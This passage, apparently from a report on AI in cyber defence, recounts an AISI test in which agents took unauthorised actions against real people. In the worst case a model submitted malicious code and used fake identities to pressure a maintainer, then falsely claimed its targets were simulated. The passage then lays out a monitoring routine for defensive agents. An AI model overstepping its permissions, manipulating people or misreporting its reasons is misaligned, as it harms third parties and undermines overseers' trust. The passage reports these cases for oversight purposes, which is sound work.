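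A July 2026 test by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) had much more serious results. AISI's *Incident Report* describes 122 runs in which agents had to solve a security challenge on a simulated network. In ten runs, an agent took unauthorised action against real people or organisations. Nine of these were among the 43 runs that used Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5. In the worst case, the model submitted malicious code to a real open-source project and created fake identities to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no evidence of resulting harm.

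The figure of nine in 43 is not an estimate of how often a defensive product would do this, because the conditions were unusual. AISI had deliberately allowed internet access and switched off the developers' filters against misuse, and in some runs faulty instructions made the task look impossible by legitimate means. The runs were also not independent, because one agent left accounts and messages online that later agents found and used.

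The case does show that an agent's explanations are weak evidence of safety. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated the test in simulation. The model often justified its attacks by saying that the targets were simulated, though it had no valid reason to think so. It also often attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. Asking an agent whether an action is safe therefore cannot replace restricting what it can do.

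AISI had accepted the risk of internet access with earlier models and did not reconsider it quickly enough as models improved. Its general security monitoring detected the unusual traffic on 28 July, three days after the behaviour began, and staff stopped all the runs within an hour. AISI concludes that monitoring designed for the test could have blocked the actions as they happened.

### A monitoring routine

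Before a company lets a system isolate laptops automatically, it can run the system in parallel and record what it would have done while analysts work as before. If the system proposes ten isolations a day, it will propose 300 in a month, and if none of them is wrong, the true share of wrong isolations is probably below 1 per cent. Somebody has to investigate each disagreement between the system and the analysts, since the analysts may be wrong. A parallel run does not show the effects of acting, such as how attackers respond when they lose access to a machine.

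Once the system is live, the company should plant test attacks, because real attacks that the system misses are hard to see. It should use a fixed set of old cases to check whether the system has changed, and a regularly renewed set, based on recent attacks, to check for changes in the attacks themselves. If the system still catches everything in the fixed set but less and less of the renewed one, the cause is drift. Small declines take time to detect. With 20 planted attacks a week, a fall in the detection rate from 95 to 90 per cent means only one more miss a week on average. After ten weeks, the system will have caught about 180 of 200 attacks instead of 190, a difference that is unlikely to be due to chance.

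The company should also track how often analysts override the system for each type of machine and action. A sudden rise for one type, such as database servers, may mean that the system has begun to make wrong decisions about them. A fall is harder to interpret, because either the system has improved or the analysts have stopped checking its decisions. Having someone independently review a few accepted decisions each week helps to distinguish between these two explanations.

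The defence needs a new test whenever the model or the agent's instructions, tools or permissions change. Where the vendor allows it, the company should keep to a fixed version of the model so that it is not updated without the company's knowledge. When a new version is available, the company can run it alongside the old one, repeat both sets of planted attacks, and release it in stages.

Frequent changes limit how much evidence can accumulate, because a clean record applies only to the version that produced it. A system that takes 1,000 actions a day needs a month to reach 30,000. If the vendor replaces the model every month, the company will have just enough evidence to claim a harm rate below 1 in 10,000 when that model is retired. For very rare harms, limits on what the system can do are therefore better protection than its record.

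The company should decide in advance which test results will restrict what the system may do without approval. It might, for instance, allow at most 2 per cent wrong isolations and require the system to catch at least 85 per cent of new planted attacks. For hospital servers, the system could go back to asking for approval whenever it fails either test. For laptops, waiting for approval could let ransomware spread, so returning to the previous model may be safer, if the company has kept it and it still passes the same tests.
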